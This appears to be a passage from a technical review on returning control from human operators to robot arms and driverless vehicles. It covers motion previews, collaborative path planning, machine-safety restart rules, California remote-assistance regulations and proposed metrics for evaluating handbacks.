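*Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in which the policy requests help when a trained score is high enough, but Astra decides when to return control. The software requests a fresh prediction before the policy resumes, and it normally waits six predictions, or about 30 actions, between requests for help. This wait prevents rapid switching, but after a bad return it could leave a struggling policy without help unless the score crosses a higher emergency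 threshold.

### Ending the attempt instead

In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoid handing control back to the policy when collecting training data. The operator moves the robot back to a familiar earlier state, then completes the current step, and the attempt ends there. In three real two-armed tasks and one simulated task, policies trained this way did better than those from earlier methods and needed only a tenth of the data-collection time.

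Hu and colleagues end the attempt because continuing would record later steps from situations created partly by the policy and partly by a person. This is a sensible precaution for training data, but the recordings never include the policy resuming after a human correction. If somebody corrects the deployed robot and lets go halfway through a task, its training gives little evidence of what will happen next. The policy also practices the later steps only when it completes the early ones without help.

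Tang and Zhi instead solve the data problem by storing each correction as a separate recording, so no training example mixes human and policy control. They let the run continue after a correction, which exposes the policy to real handbacks and allows several corrections in one run.

A working robot has to continue its task after a takeover, but its designers could return control only between items. If a cup jams, the operator would place it, move the arm to its usual starting pose and let the robot begin the next cup. She would have more to do at each takeover, and the robot would still need to know which slots were full, but the policy would resume from a pose it had started from many times before.

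## Showing what the robot will do before it resumes

Before *AutoIntervene* returns control to a robot arm, its software compares the policy's next actions with those from successful runs. The software could also draw the policy's next actions on the operator's screen, so she could object before the arm moves. She may know, for example, that the cup the arm is about to pick up is cracked, which a comparison with past runs would not reveal.

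Previews differ in what they show:

| What the operator sees | Where it comes from | What she can do |
|---|---|---|
| The next path | A planner's trajectory or a policy's action chunk, drawn over the scene | Approve it, choose or draw another, or refuse |
| The next task step | The current entry in the robot's list of steps, in words | Approve it or name a different step |
| The inferred goal | A probability for each possible goal, based on her steering | Keep steering until the right goal stands out |
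| A learned preference | The path under the new weights, next to the old path | Keep the change, undo it or limit it to this trip |
| A predicted video | A model that generates images of the expected outcome | Approve it, pick another candidate or refuse |

Some mistakes show up in several kinds of preview. If an arm is about to return to the crate's rim with an empty gripper, the drawn path leads to the rim and the step display reads "place cup 4". Other mistakes show up in only one kind. If the arm is about to fetch the right cup for the wrong slot, it starts along the correct path, so the operator can catch the mistake early only from the step display.

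### Plans that vehicles send for approval

Motional's vehicles already send a proposed plan with their requests for help. After the operator approves it or suggests another path, the ADS rechecks its surroundings when it is about to act and drives only if it can do so safely, according to Motional's letter to Markey.

Zoox's operators can see the actions the ADS plans to take. Zoox's letter doesn't mention whether they also see the plan the ADS makes after receiving a suggestion, which is the plan the vehicle will follow.

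Wolf and Diermeyer note that both companies also show operators a simplified picture of the road layout and detected objects beside the camera video, and Motional's picture includes traffic lights. An operator can compare the picture with the video and notice, for instance, that the software has missed a cone. The companies haven't published their complete interfaces, so outsiders can't tell how prominent the planned path is.

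A display can also indicate who has control without showing where the vehicle will go. Wolf and Diermeyer's prototype has a green tint while the vehicle drives itself and a blue one when it needs human input. In Colley, Westhauser and colleagues' *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a message appears when a vehicle can drive on by itself. They added it partly because, in an earlier project, 15 people monitoring ten automated trucks were unsure when a truck could take over again.

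Previews matter more when operators give high-level commands and the vehicle works out the manoeuvre. Tener and Lanir (2025), in *Guiding, not Driving*, designed an interface for this kind of control and tested it with 14 expert teleoperators. If an operator tells the vehicle to go round a van, it could take any of several paths, and she can't know which one unless the vehicle shows her.

### Choosing among suggested paths

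In collaborative planning, the vehicle computes several possible paths and the operator picks one. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (2022) describes earlier versions that generated many candidates, grouped similar ones with a clustering algorithm, and showed the best path from each group. Clustering keeps the operator from having to choose among a dozen paths that all pass a van on the left.

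*Dynamic Collaborative Path Planning for Remote Assistance of Highly-Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović and Diermeyer, 2023) describes a system that explains each path it offers a remote operator. The vehicle stops when it can't continue within its normal driving rules. The software then temporarily treats areas such as bus driveways, parking spaces and sidewalks as drivable, and allows the vehicle to cross solid lines. It searches for up to three routes, because more might overwhelm the operator, and turns them into paths the vehicle can physically drive. The operator sees which rule each path relaxes or which extra area it uses, and becomes responsible for the legality of the path she chooses. If her choice is valid, the vehicle follows it. The vehicle can still stop at any point and ask again, and it returns to its normal map when the assistance ends.

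The software highlights the path with the lowest cost. For each segment of road, the cost combines the distance $d$ with a preference value $p$, which is higher for areas the designers would rather use:

$$c = w_1 d + \frac{w_2}{p}$$

Suppose a 40-metre route crosses a bus driveway with a preference of 5, and a 30-metre route uses a sidewalk with a preference of 3. With $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 30$, the costs are 46 and 40, so the software recommends the sidewalk. If $w_2$ is 90 instead, the costs are 58 and 60, and it recommends the driveway. The operator sees the label "sidewalk" but not the weights, so they can infer from the highlight only that the path scored best under the designers' settings.

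Taken literally, the formula would also make the software favour a path that breaks an extra rule, because the preference for a segment is the sum of the values for everything the segment relaxes. If the sidewalk route also crossed a solid line with a preference of 1, $p$ would rise from 3 to 4 and the cost would fall from 60 to 52.5. The labels would let an operator catch this if she read them instead of accepting the highlighted path.

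Majstorović and Diermeyer demonstrated the method in simulation. Colley and colleagues provide a better test of how people cope with suggested paths. Twenty-three people with no experience of remote control guided one to four simulated vehicles through motorway roadworks by clicking waypoints, drawing a path with the mouse or choosing among suggested paths.

| Method | Usability (0–100, higher is better) | Workload (20-point scale, lower is better) |
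|---|---|---|
| Choosing a suggested path | 82.5 | 6.1 |
| Clicking waypoints | 65.2 | 8.0 |
| Drawing a path | 58.5 | 9.7 |

Participants also preferred choosing a path, and it kept the vehicles closer to the middle of their lanes. One reason is that it took less input. Without zooming out, getting a vehicle through the roadworks needed at least three choices, compared with seven waypoint inputs or ten drawn paths. The study shows that choosing is easier than drawing, but it had no transmission delay. It also did not compare good suggestions with deliberately bad ones, so it does not show whether people would refuse a path when they should.

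### Correcting what the vehicle detects

An operator can instead edit the vehicle's model of its surroundings, a method called perception modification. If the software misclassifies heavy rain as an obstacle, she marks the obstacle as false and the vehicle plans its own way through.

In *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues, 2024), eight experts ranked this method and five others on five simulated problems. The table compares this method with collaborative planning and with shared control, in which the operator steers and the software prevents collisions. A rank of 1 is best.

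| Problem | Choosing a path | Correcting perception | Shared control |
|---|---|---|---|
| False obstacle in a one-way street | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Unmapped roadworks | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Wrongly parked car at a junction | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Double-parked car beside a solid line | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Left turn across busy traffic | 4 | 6 | 1 |

Correcting perception works well when the vehicle is stuck because of one specific mistake. During the left turn there was no obvious mistake to correct, and half of the experts thought the method couldn't solve the problem.

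The experts ranked choosing a path as the safest method if the operator makes a mistake, because she does so little. But they ranked it fifth of six for controllability (how well the operator can judge a situation and act to fix it), ahead of only correcting perception. One reason was that the operator generally can't change her decision after sending it, and the experts assumed that for some problems she could disconnect immediately. With both methods, the preview may be her last chance to notice a mistake.

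A wrong correction is especially dangerous because it can disable the check that would have stopped the vehicle. If an operator deletes a real obstacle, the software may accept a path through it. In Austin, a robotaxi drove past a school bus because of the same weakness, after receiving a wrong answer about the bus. A vehicle could reduce the risk by showing the operator the path that results from each correction and asking them to approve it too. An operator who had clicked on the wrong object might then see the path run through something solid in the video.

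Both methods need access to the vehicle's internal software. *Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs* (2025) points out that collaborative planning is hard to transfer between vehicles because it depends closely on each vehicle's planner. The paper proposes a framework that lets remote assistance use the vehicle's existing planner, so developers don't have to build a second one.

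### Drawing an arm's next motion

Software can calculate the position of a robot arm's gripper from each set of planned joint angles and draw the resulting path. *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* (Rosen, Whitney and colleagues, 2017) tested whether such drawings help people predict collisions. Thirty-two people judged whether each of 14 arm motions would hit blocks on a table.

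Participants had three ways to judge whether the robot arm would collide with something. A Microsoft HoloLens headset displayed the planned motion as a series of blue arms overlaid on the real table. A monitor displayed the same arms in a 3D scan of the table, which participants could rotate with a mouse and keyboard. The third way had no preview, so participants watched the real arm move and pressed a stop button if they expected a collision.

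| Condition | Correct judgements | Average time | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headset | 76% | 12.0 seconds | 35.4 |
| Monitor | 66% | 19.4 seconds | 42.3 |
| No preview | 60% | Not comparable | 37.1 |

Participants were significantly more accurate with the headset than with either alternative, and took 38% less time than with the monitor. The abstract gives a 62% reduction, but that seems to be the share of the time that remained. Participants were not significantly more accurate with the monitor than when watching the arm. They called the monitor cumbersome and confusing, mostly because they had to move the virtual camera.

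This matters for handbacks because a remote operator can't look at the real table through a headset and may have only a monitor. She might do better with the path drawn on the camera video, which the study did not test. Even with the headset, people misjudged about three motions in 14. The virtual blue arms sometimes didn't line up with the real arm, and the headset couldn't hide a virtual arm behind a real block. A preview should therefore be used in addition to a collision check rather than in place of one.

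The comparison between the headset and no preview is also less certain than the comparison between the two displays. Every participant did the task without a preview first, so practice could explain some of the headset's advantage. The order of the two displays alternated.

Flying robots have no face or arms to signal where they are going. Walker, Hedayati and colleagues (2018), in *Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality*, explored headset displays for them. According to VRROOM's *AR Makes Robots Better Co-Workers*, one design, NavPoints, draws lines from the robot through each of its future destinations in order. For a robot arm in a crowded space, a line tracing only the gripper's path would not show some collisions, because the elbow can hit things too. Drawing the whole arm, as Rosen and colleagues did, can show them.

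These displays let the operator refuse a motion but not necessarily fix it. In *Communicating and controlling robot arm motion intent through mixed-reality head-mounted displays*, Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2019) used the headset to control an arm's motion as well as display it. An operator who saw that a path would clip the crate could then correct it instead of taking over again.

### Showing the goal and the lesson

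A path preview may be too short to reveal the robot's goal. Mullen, Mosier and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback*, built a display for an arm that works out a person's goal while they steer it with a joystick. The software knows the possible goals, such as the upper and lower shelves, and keeps a probability $b(g)$ for each. It updates them after every joystick input $a_h$ in state $s$:

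$$b^{t+1}(g) \propto P(a_h \mid s, g)\, b^t(g)$$

Suppose the robot starts by giving each of two shelves a 50% chance of being the person's goal, and the person pushes down. If that push is four times as likely from someone aiming for the lower shelf as from someone aiming for the upper one, the probability of the lower shelf rises to 80%. The headset shows a path to each shelf. The path to an unlikely goal fades until it disappears, and the path to a likely goal turns from grey to bright orange. When only the right path remains, the person can let go.

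People may look away before then, so the system also includes a wristband that squeezes the wrist when the robot reaches a point where the likely goals require different movements, and vibrates to suggest which direction of input would help most. If the arm is a metre from two equally likely shelves 40 cm apart, the software's penalty for heading between them is small because either shelf is still easy to reach. At 10 cm away, the penalty is about six times as large, so the wristband should prompt the person then.

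Ten people used the system in four tasks while playing a game on a separate screen. The headset display alone didn't significantly reduce the time they spent steering, compared with a display on the game's screen or with the wristband alone. Combining the headset and wristband did significantly reduce it, and participants taught the robot more efficiently. A preview helps only if the operator looks at it, and an operator who has just solved a problem may already be turning to the next one. Ten participants is a small sample but typical of the field. Of the 195 papers Hagenow and colleagues reviewed, 41 had fewer than two participants, and the median among the larger studies was ten.

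#### What the robot learned from a correction

In the earlier example, a push that lowered a coffee mug also reduced the robot's caution around a laptop. The software could reveal this by planning the rest of the trip with both the old and the new weights and drawing the two paths where they differ. The operator would see that the new path crosses the laptop, and could restore the robot's caution before the mug reached the laptop.

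This display covers only the current arrangement of the desk, so if there were no laptop that day, the two paths might look identical. The software could also show the new behaviour in a few other arrangements. Mullen and colleagues cite a similar approach by Huang and colleagues, in which a robot displays informative examples of its learned behaviour on a screen so that people can infer its objective.

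#### The next step in words

A robot that runs a list of steps can display the next one. "Next: place cup 4 in slot 4" takes a second to read, and an operator who has just placed cup 4 herself would see the mistake. She could then select "pick up cup 5", much as operators of the 2012 PR2 robot chose the step it continued from.

A single learned policy has no list of steps to show the operator. Another model could predict the next step from the camera images, but the policy might do something else. Showing that prediction would give the operator false confidence, so the software should display it only if the policy also takes it as an input.

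### Video of the future

A drawn path shows where the arm will go but not what will happen to the objects it touches. In some recent learned policies, a video model uses the current camera image and the instruction to generate a video of the next few seconds before the robot acts. A second network then computes the movements that would take the robot from each image to the next. Other policies generate the images and the actions together.

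The operator could watch the video before approving. If it shows the arm pressing a cup into a slot that is already full, she can refuse, even if she would have struggled to spot the same mistake from a line on the screen. But she can't normally edit a video by hand, so she would have to change the instruction, for example from "pack the cup" to "pack the blue cup in slot 5", and wait for a new video.

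In a related method, the policy proposes several action chunks, and a world model (a network trained to predict the results of actions) predicts the outcome of each. A person or a vision-language model then chooses one.

If each proposal independently has a 60% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is $1 - 0.4^3$, or 94%, with three proposals and 99.9% with eight. After a jam, though, the proposals are unlikely to be independent. The policy may never have encountered a gripper in that position, so all eight could fail for the same reason. The chooser therefore needs the option of rejecting every proposal, in which case the operator should keep control.

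The world model has the same weakness. If its training videos contain few jams, its predictions are least reliable after a jam. It might generate a video of a successful grasp because most of the grasps in its training data succeeded. The video can also look convincing when it is wrong, whereas a drawn path at least accurately shows the commands. The operator would be better informed by seeing both, with the path drawn over the current camera image and the video beside it.

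After the robot starts, the software can also compare new camera images with the predicted video and stop the arm if they differ too much, for instance if the video shows a cup in the gripper and the camera doesn't. This can't prevent the failed grasp, but it keeps the arm from carrying an empty gripper to the crate.

### Why the motion can differ from the preview

An operator who approves a preview expects the robot to do what it showed. There are several reasons why it might not.

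The scene can change after approval. Motional's vehicles make a second check, but like Waymo's checks on advice, it is better at catching new obstacles than changes in something the software couldn't interpret.

The software can change the path after the operator chooses it. In the collaborative planning that *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* describes, the vehicle optimises the chosen path to make it smoother and avoid obstacles. Majstorović and Diermeyer's vehicle also refines the chosen path. These changes are usually improvements, but the operator hasn't seen them.

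A learned policy makes new predictions as the robot moves. The single arm that Ai and colleagues used executes eight actions between predictions, so a five-second motion involves about 19 predictions. The operator could preview only the first, because each later one depends on camera images the robot has not yet taken.

Many policies also choose actions partly at random. A diffusion policy, for example, starts with random numbers and gradually turns them into actions. If there is a roll of tape in front of the arm, one sample might go left of it and another right. If the software draws a second sample after the operator approves a preview of the first, the preview gives little information about what the arm will do. Reusing the same random numbers helps only if the camera images stay almost the same.

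The simplest solution to the last two problems is for the robot to execute exactly the actions it previewed, without sensing again. This works for a short, careful first movement, such as lifting clear of the crate. It is risky for a longer movement, because if a cup slides 4 cm after the operator approves the preview, the gripper will close in the wrong place.

### Holding the robot to what it showed

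The robot can keep sensing and still be bound by its preview. When the operator approves a path $\xi$, the software stores it with the time of approval $t_0$ and the arm's pose $q_0$. The robot may start only if

$$t - t_0 \leq T \quad \text{and} \quad \|q - q_0\| \leq \epsilon_0$$

and may continue only while its position $x$ stays close to the approved path:

$$\text{dist}(x, \xi) \leq \epsilon$$

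Here $T$ is the expiry time, $\epsilon_0$ is the allowed error in the starting pose, and $\epsilon$ is the allowed distance from the path. If any condition fails, the robot holds still, shows a new preview and asks again. The software should check the last condition on each new prediction before executing it, so that the robot stops before it strays.

For example, an operator approves a path to cup 5 that passes 6 cm from the roll of tape, and the arm may depart from that path by up to 3 cm. Its next three predictions depart by 0.4, 1.1 and 1.8 cm, so it continues. The fourth departs by 4.2 cm because the policy has begun to route the arm round the other side of the tape. The arm stops, and the operator sees the new route before the arm takes it.

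The tolerance has to suit the surroundings. If it is too small, the arm will stop for every minor adjustment, and if it is too large, the approved region will include the tape. The software could check the whole region for obstacles and draw it as a tube instead of a line, so that the operator approves everywhere the arm might go. Near the cup, the tolerance could be wider in directions without obstacles, so that the gripper can follow the cup if it has moved slightly.

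A path can change in an important way without moving far. Two paths on either side of a thin post might be only 10 cm apart, but a cable hanging from the gripper would snag on one and not the other. The software should also ask again if the path switches to a different side of an object. Vehicles need the same rule, since a small shift can put a car on the wrong side of a traffic cone.

The expiry time depends on how fast the relevant parts of the scene can change. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 2 metres in about 1.4 seconds, so a five-second-old approval is poor evidence that a path is clear of people, and the software has to keep checking for them itself. The expiry time protects against changes that the software can't detect, such as a driver returning to a delivery van that the operator judged to be parked. For a crate on a quiet table, the approval could last for minutes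 and end early if anything near the path moves, which the monitor in *PATCH* could detect.

Companies already use some of these ideas. May Mobility's letter describes controls that prevent its vehicles from executing "expired or unauthorized commands". The letter lists these controls under cybersecurity, so their main purpose may be to stop an attacker from replaying an old message. They would also stop a legitimate answer that arrived too late, though the letter doesn't give the time limit. Majstorović and Diermeyer's vehicle validates each choice and asks again if it is invalid.

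The user studies give little evidence of how people would respond to such a system. In Rosen and colleagues' headset and monitor conditions, the arm never moved, so participants never saw a motion depart from its preview. Operators might find repeated requests annoying, or they might trust the robot more because it stopped as it had indicated it would.

### When approving becomes a habit

An operator who approves a hundred good previews in a row may stop examining them. Designs that make approval quick can encourage this, because accepting a highlighted path or proposed plan takes the least effort.

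An operator could catch more mistakes if the software asked her to check fewer previews. Suppose she receives 100 previews a day, two of which are wrong, and notices three-quarters of the wrong ones she examines carefully. If she examines only half of the previews carefully, she catches an average of 0.75 mistakes a day. Now suppose the software asks her about only the 20 previews it rates most doubtful, which include 80% of the mistakes. If she examines all 20 carefully, she catches an average of 1.2 mistakes a day.

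She would not see the other 20% of mistakes before they happened, because the software wrongly gave them high confidence scores. A handback is a good reason to show a preview whatever the confidence score, because the policy has just failed and somebody has changed the scene. After the first movement succeeds, the software can go back to asking her only when its confidence is low.

The wording of the request can help too. An operator can easily say yes to "Approve path?" without checking the plan, whereas "The arm will return to the crate with an empty gripper" gives her a fact to check. Some systems might show the preview for two seconds and then move unless she objects. This saves her a click, but the robot will also move if she has looked away.

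## Rules for restarting and ways to measure a handback

An operator can check a preview only if the robot waits for her. For decades, safety standards have made factory machines wait for people by treating resetting a stop and starting the machine as separate steps.

### Resetting a stop must not start the machine

An emergency stop button latches when pressed, and the machine stays still until a person releases it. Under the current edition of ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, the release must be intentional and may allow a restart but not cause one (ISO, *Safety of machinery*, 2015). The rule is at least 30 years old, since a diagram by ISO (1996) already showed the reset first, followed by a machine that "can be restarted".

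Suppose a worker stops a conveyor to free her sleeve, and a colleague who can't see her releases the stop button. The conveyor doesn't move until somebody also presses start, so there is still time to notice her.

Pilz, a maker of safety equipment, writes in *When the emergency stop is operated on a machine* that people may reset an emergency stop only at the device that was pressed, even if the plant has a central control room. If somebody presses the button beside a teleoperated arm, a remote operator therefore can't reset it from another building. IDEC, a switch maker, adds in *Intended resetting* that people should find the cause of the stop and confirm that the machine is safe before they reset it.

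Similar conditions apply to safeguards such as gates. *Manual reset function*, a forum post that quotes a standard on safety controls, describes a reset that works only when every safeguard is operating and that must not start motion by itself.

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, has the same rule for emergency stops and a related one for modes. Selecting a mode must not start the machine, so the person must also operate a start control. A handback is a change of mode, but robot-learning systems often combine selecting the mode and starting the robot in one action. On the arms that Ai and colleagues built, letting go of the grip both selects autonomy and sets the arm moving. A separate start pedal would give the operator time to check the arm, but would add one action per correction.

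### Manual modes on industrial robots

The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the ISO safety standard for industrial robots, added previously separate ISO guidance on robots that work beside people. In manual reduced-speed mode, the tool may move at no more than 250 mm per second, and the arm moves only while a person holds a three-position switch in its middle position. The arm stops if the person lets go or squeezes harder, because a startled person may do either.

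Ai and colleagues' robot arms start moving by themselves when a person lets go, so someone used to industrial robots, which stop when the operator releases the grip, might let go to stop the arm and set it moving instead.

The speed limit reduces the harm from a surprise but leaves little time to react, since an arm moving at 250 mm per second travels 12.5 cm in half a second. The limit doesn't apply in automatic mode, where people depend on fences or, if they share the robot's space, on limits to speed, distance or force.

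### A deliberate restart of the wrong plan

These rules are meant to prevent motion that no policy or person commanded, such as the simulated arm's 170 mm lunge when its controller came back on.

Restart rules don't prevent a person from deliberately restarting a wrong plan. In the cup example, the operator could press the emergency stop, free the gripper, set the cup in its slot, inspect the crate, reset the button, step back and press start. She would have followed every rule, but the arm would still return to the rim with an empty gripper. She would have checked for trapped hands and damaged parts, but she couldn't see the arm's queue of actions or its scene model. Cruise control's "resume" button has the same weakness.

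Designers could keep the start control inactive until the robot has displayed its next step, so that the operator has to request that specific movement.

### Guidance and law on remote advice

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an SAE-affiliated industry group, wrote guidance on remote assistance for self-driving vehicles, *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (SAE International, 2023). It outlines a process for giving that assistance, with examples of what may prompt a request, data that could help the vehicle and training to consider.

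The consortium's best practices are voluntary. All of its members must agree before it publishes one (SAE Update, 2024), so a best practice probably includes little that a member would refuse to do. In August 2026 the consortium added SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026), which covers how companies train, qualify and assess remote assistants.

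International terminology is still unsettled. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal in United Nations talks to explain that "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" mean the same thing and to refer readers to the AVSC's 2023 document.

#### California

California has binding rules, which its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced in April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The DMV's testing rules, *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*, set out the detailed requirements for remote staff. Its deployment rules, the *Order to Adopt* for Article 3.8, apply the same requirements to vehicles in public service.

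| Subject | What companies must do | What the provision leaves to them |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Let assistants stop a vehicle and keep it out of autonomous mode | When the vehicle may leave that state, and when it should reject advice |
| Training | Teach and test assistants on the ADS, their tools and when to escalate, and certify them for each type of request | The standard an assistant has to reach |
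| Records | List which requests each assistant is certified to answer | Whether to record each answer |
| Latency | Describe the average and maximum, and how they tested that the vehicle copes | How much delay is too much |

Assistants must also hold a valid driver's licence. Remote drivers need a permit from the DMV and a clean enough driving record. When companies apply to run driverless vehicles, they submit the latency figures as part of their safety case, a structured argument that the vehicles are safe enough. Aurora and Tesla, which gave Senator Markey no latency figures, would therefore have to give them to the DMV to run driverless vehicles in California.

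One provision controls a restart directly. During a traffic stop or vehicle inspection, an assistant may not make the vehicle move unless a police officer directs it.

#### What California counts

Companies testing autonomous vehicles in California used to report every deactivation of autonomous mode. The California DMV dropped this requirement because the count included routine and precautionary takeovers and gave little insight into safety, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026). Companies now report a test driver's takeover only when the driver was responding to a failure that prevented the automated driving system from driving reliably.

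The old disengagement count was hard to interpret. A letter to Waymo from Senator Markey's office (February 2026) cites a former remote operator who reportedly had to disengage the system about 30 times a day, whereas Waymo reported 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles for 2020. The letter says the reason for the discrepancy is unclear, and the two figures may count different events. Still, a full count of takeovers would have shown roughly how many handbacks there were, which the new reports can't show.

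New monthly reports cover vehicles that get stuck in a traffic lane until somebody drives or retrieves them. Companies must report how many minutes each vehicle was stopped, whether the ADS or remote assistance tried to move it, and how it left. These reports measure failures to resume, so they would not include a vehicle that resumes promptly after acting on a wrong answer, as happened in Austin.

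A surprise after a handback might appear in a police notice. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue one when they see a driverless vehicle commit a traffic violation, and the company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours. The notice must include the violation, time and place, but it need not include whether a remote assistant had just answered a question. The DMV can ask the company for more information.

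#### Federal action

Federal regulators have mostly acted after incidents. The Next Web's *Amazon's Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* reports that in July 2026 the head of NHTSA told developers to stop their vehicles from interfering with first responders by the end of the month. In the incident behind the recall, a remote employee instructed the Zoox vehicle to reverse, and first responders then blocked the area with cones. The deadline may change how vehicles behave at emergencies, but it doesn't set a general condition for restarting.

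### Returning a car that responders have moved

Police officers and firefighters sometimes have to move a driverless car themselves. Under Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025), which covers the company's Jaguar cars, the responder first calls Waymo, either by telephone or by pressing a disengage button on the steering wheel. They identify themselves and ask the staff to authorise manual mode. They then confirm the change by trying to shift gear or to turn the car on or off, neither of which works in autonomous mode.

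A Waymo car won't drive itself while a door is open, the car is in Park, the parking brake is on or an airbag has deployed. Waymo tells responders to open a door and keep one open until they have turned the car off or cut its 12-volt supply. Somebody could close the door without realising that it was keeping the car from driving itself, so an open door isn't a lasting stop in the way a latched emergency button is.

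The guide has no matching procedure for returning the car to autonomy. After a traffic stop, Waymo's staff can ask the officer to confirm that the car may continue by itself. When responders have taken manual control, Waymo can send roadside staff to move the car, and presumably the company's staff decide when it drives itself again. California requires such guides to explain how to recognise autonomous mode, switch it off and check that it is off, but not how to switch it back on.

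Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* describes an indicator for a car whose autonomous mode is off but "can be re-engaged". The indicator would help a responder who wrongly assumed that the car could no longer drive itself, but it doesn't show where the car would go.

It makes sense for the company to control the return to autonomy, because a firefighter can't check the car's software. But the company's staff may not know why the firefighter moved the car, or that there is a hose behind it. The staff should therefore ask the responders what has changed before re-engaging autonomy, and the car should plan a new route from its current position.

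### Five measures of a handback

California's reports cover stuck vehicles and system failures but not how well restarts go. Five measures would cover much of what can go wrong. Researchers and companies have published related figures for some of them, mostly from tests designed for other purposes.

| Measure | What it counts | Closest published figures |
|---|---|---|
| Re-intervention rate | Handbacks followed by another takeover within a fixed time | Hoque and colleagues: 53 and 21 switches of control in ten trials, in both directions, with two methods |
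| First-motion error | Distance between where the operator expected the robot to be and where it is | A forum post: lunges of 170 to 180 mm in a simulator, with no operator |
| Prediction accuracy | How often the operator correctly predicts the next action | Rosen and colleagues: 60% to 76% of collision judgements correct, with no handback |
| Advice rejected | Answers that the vehicle's software refuses | Waymo: an example of delayed advice, but no rate |
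| Time to resume | Time from the release or answer to the intended movement | Waymo: "a matter of seconds" from request to advice, which leaves out the restart |

*AutoIntervene*'s precision and recall measure whether control returned at a suitable moment. The robot can still make a wrong movement after a well-timed return.

#### Re-intervention rate

Suppose an operator hands back control 40 times and takes over again within ten seconds on six of them. In four other cases, the task ends within ten seconds without a takeover, so nobody can know whether she would have stepped in. Leaving those out, the rate is

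$$\frac{6}{40-4} \approx 16.7\%$$

The takeover rate just after a handback needs a baseline, because the operator also takes over at other times. If she takes over once every 200 seconds on average while the robot works alone, the chance of a takeover in any ten seconds is $1-e^{-10/200}$, or 4.9%. A takeover is therefore more than three times as likely just after a handback.

It would also be better to report the rate for several periods, such as 2, 10 and 60 seconds, because some errors take longer to notice. A dropped cup is obvious within a second, but an arm carrying the right cup to the wrong slot may look fine for ten seconds.

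The rate also depends on when the operator decides to intervene, so researchers should also report whether the robot completed the next step, much as Shen and colleagues did for their AI supervisor's first interventions.

#### First-motion error and prediction

To measure first-motion error, the operator marks on the screen, just before releasing control, where she expects the gripper to be one second later. The software then calculates the distance between her mark, $\hat{x}$, and the gripper's actual position:

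$$e = \|x(t_0 + 1) - \hat{x}\|$$

Here $t_0$ is the moment of release, in seconds. If the operator expects the gripper to move 25 cm sideways towards the next cup, but it drops 12 cm to the rim instead, the error is $\sqrt{25^2+12^2}$, or about 28 cm. If the arm doesn't move at all, the error is 25 cm, so the measure also covers cases where the arm surprises her by staying still.

It misses an arm that starts correctly towards the wrong goal. To catch that, somebody can ask the operator to name the robot's next step before she lets go, and then check her answer. Guessing produces some correct answers, so scores need a correction for chance:

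$$\frac{p-c}{1-c}$$

Here $p$ is the share of correct answers and $c$ is the share expected from guessing. In Rosen and colleagues' collision test, guessing would have been right half the time, so the correction reduces the 76% with a headset to 52% and the 60% without a preview to 20%.

Ratings of how predictable a robot feels can't replace this test, because an operator can feel sure of what the robot will do and be wrong. But asking the question makes the operator think harder about what comes next, which could improve her answers. Asking it at only a random selection of handbacks would limit that effect.

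#### Rejected advice

The share of advice that a vehicle rejects means little by itself. Suppose two vehicle systems each receive 1,000 answers, of which 20 are wrong:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 4 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Right answers rejected | 26 of 980 | 12 of 980 |
| All answers rejected | 3% | 3% |

Systems A and B both reject 3% of answers, but A acts on 16 wrong answers and B on two. A company would have to audit its answers to tell the systems apart, and then publish separate rejection rates for right and wrong answers.

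Senator Markey's office asked in its letters for the share of remote sessions in which human input changed the vehicle's driving plan. That figure would be useful, but it could miss cases like the one in Austin. If the vehicle already had a route past the bus and was only waiting for an answer, a company might count the "No" as confirming the plan.

#### Time to resume

The letters also asked for the average and worst-case time between a person's input and the vehicle carrying it out. A shorter time isn't always better, since the Waymo vehicle that waited for a cyclist before following a suggested route was right to wait. Companies could report time spent waiting for a real obstacle separately from time spent stopped on a clear road.

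Researchers can pair the time with a count of correct restarts, like the one in the tests of *PATCH*.

#### What a log would need

A company could calculate all five measures from a short record of each handback. The record would need the times of the takeover, the release and the next takeover, the operator's last command or answer, the robot's planned and actual first movements, and whether the software accepted the advice. For a sample of handbacks, the record would also need the operator's prediction and a later judgement of whether her answer was right.

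The seven companies that answered Markey wouldn't even disclose how often their operators intervene, so outsiders can't calculate any of these rates for robotaxis. If companies publish them, they should include the number of handbacks behind each rate. Even if no operator had to take over again in 50 handbacks, the true rate of repeat takeovers could be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence.
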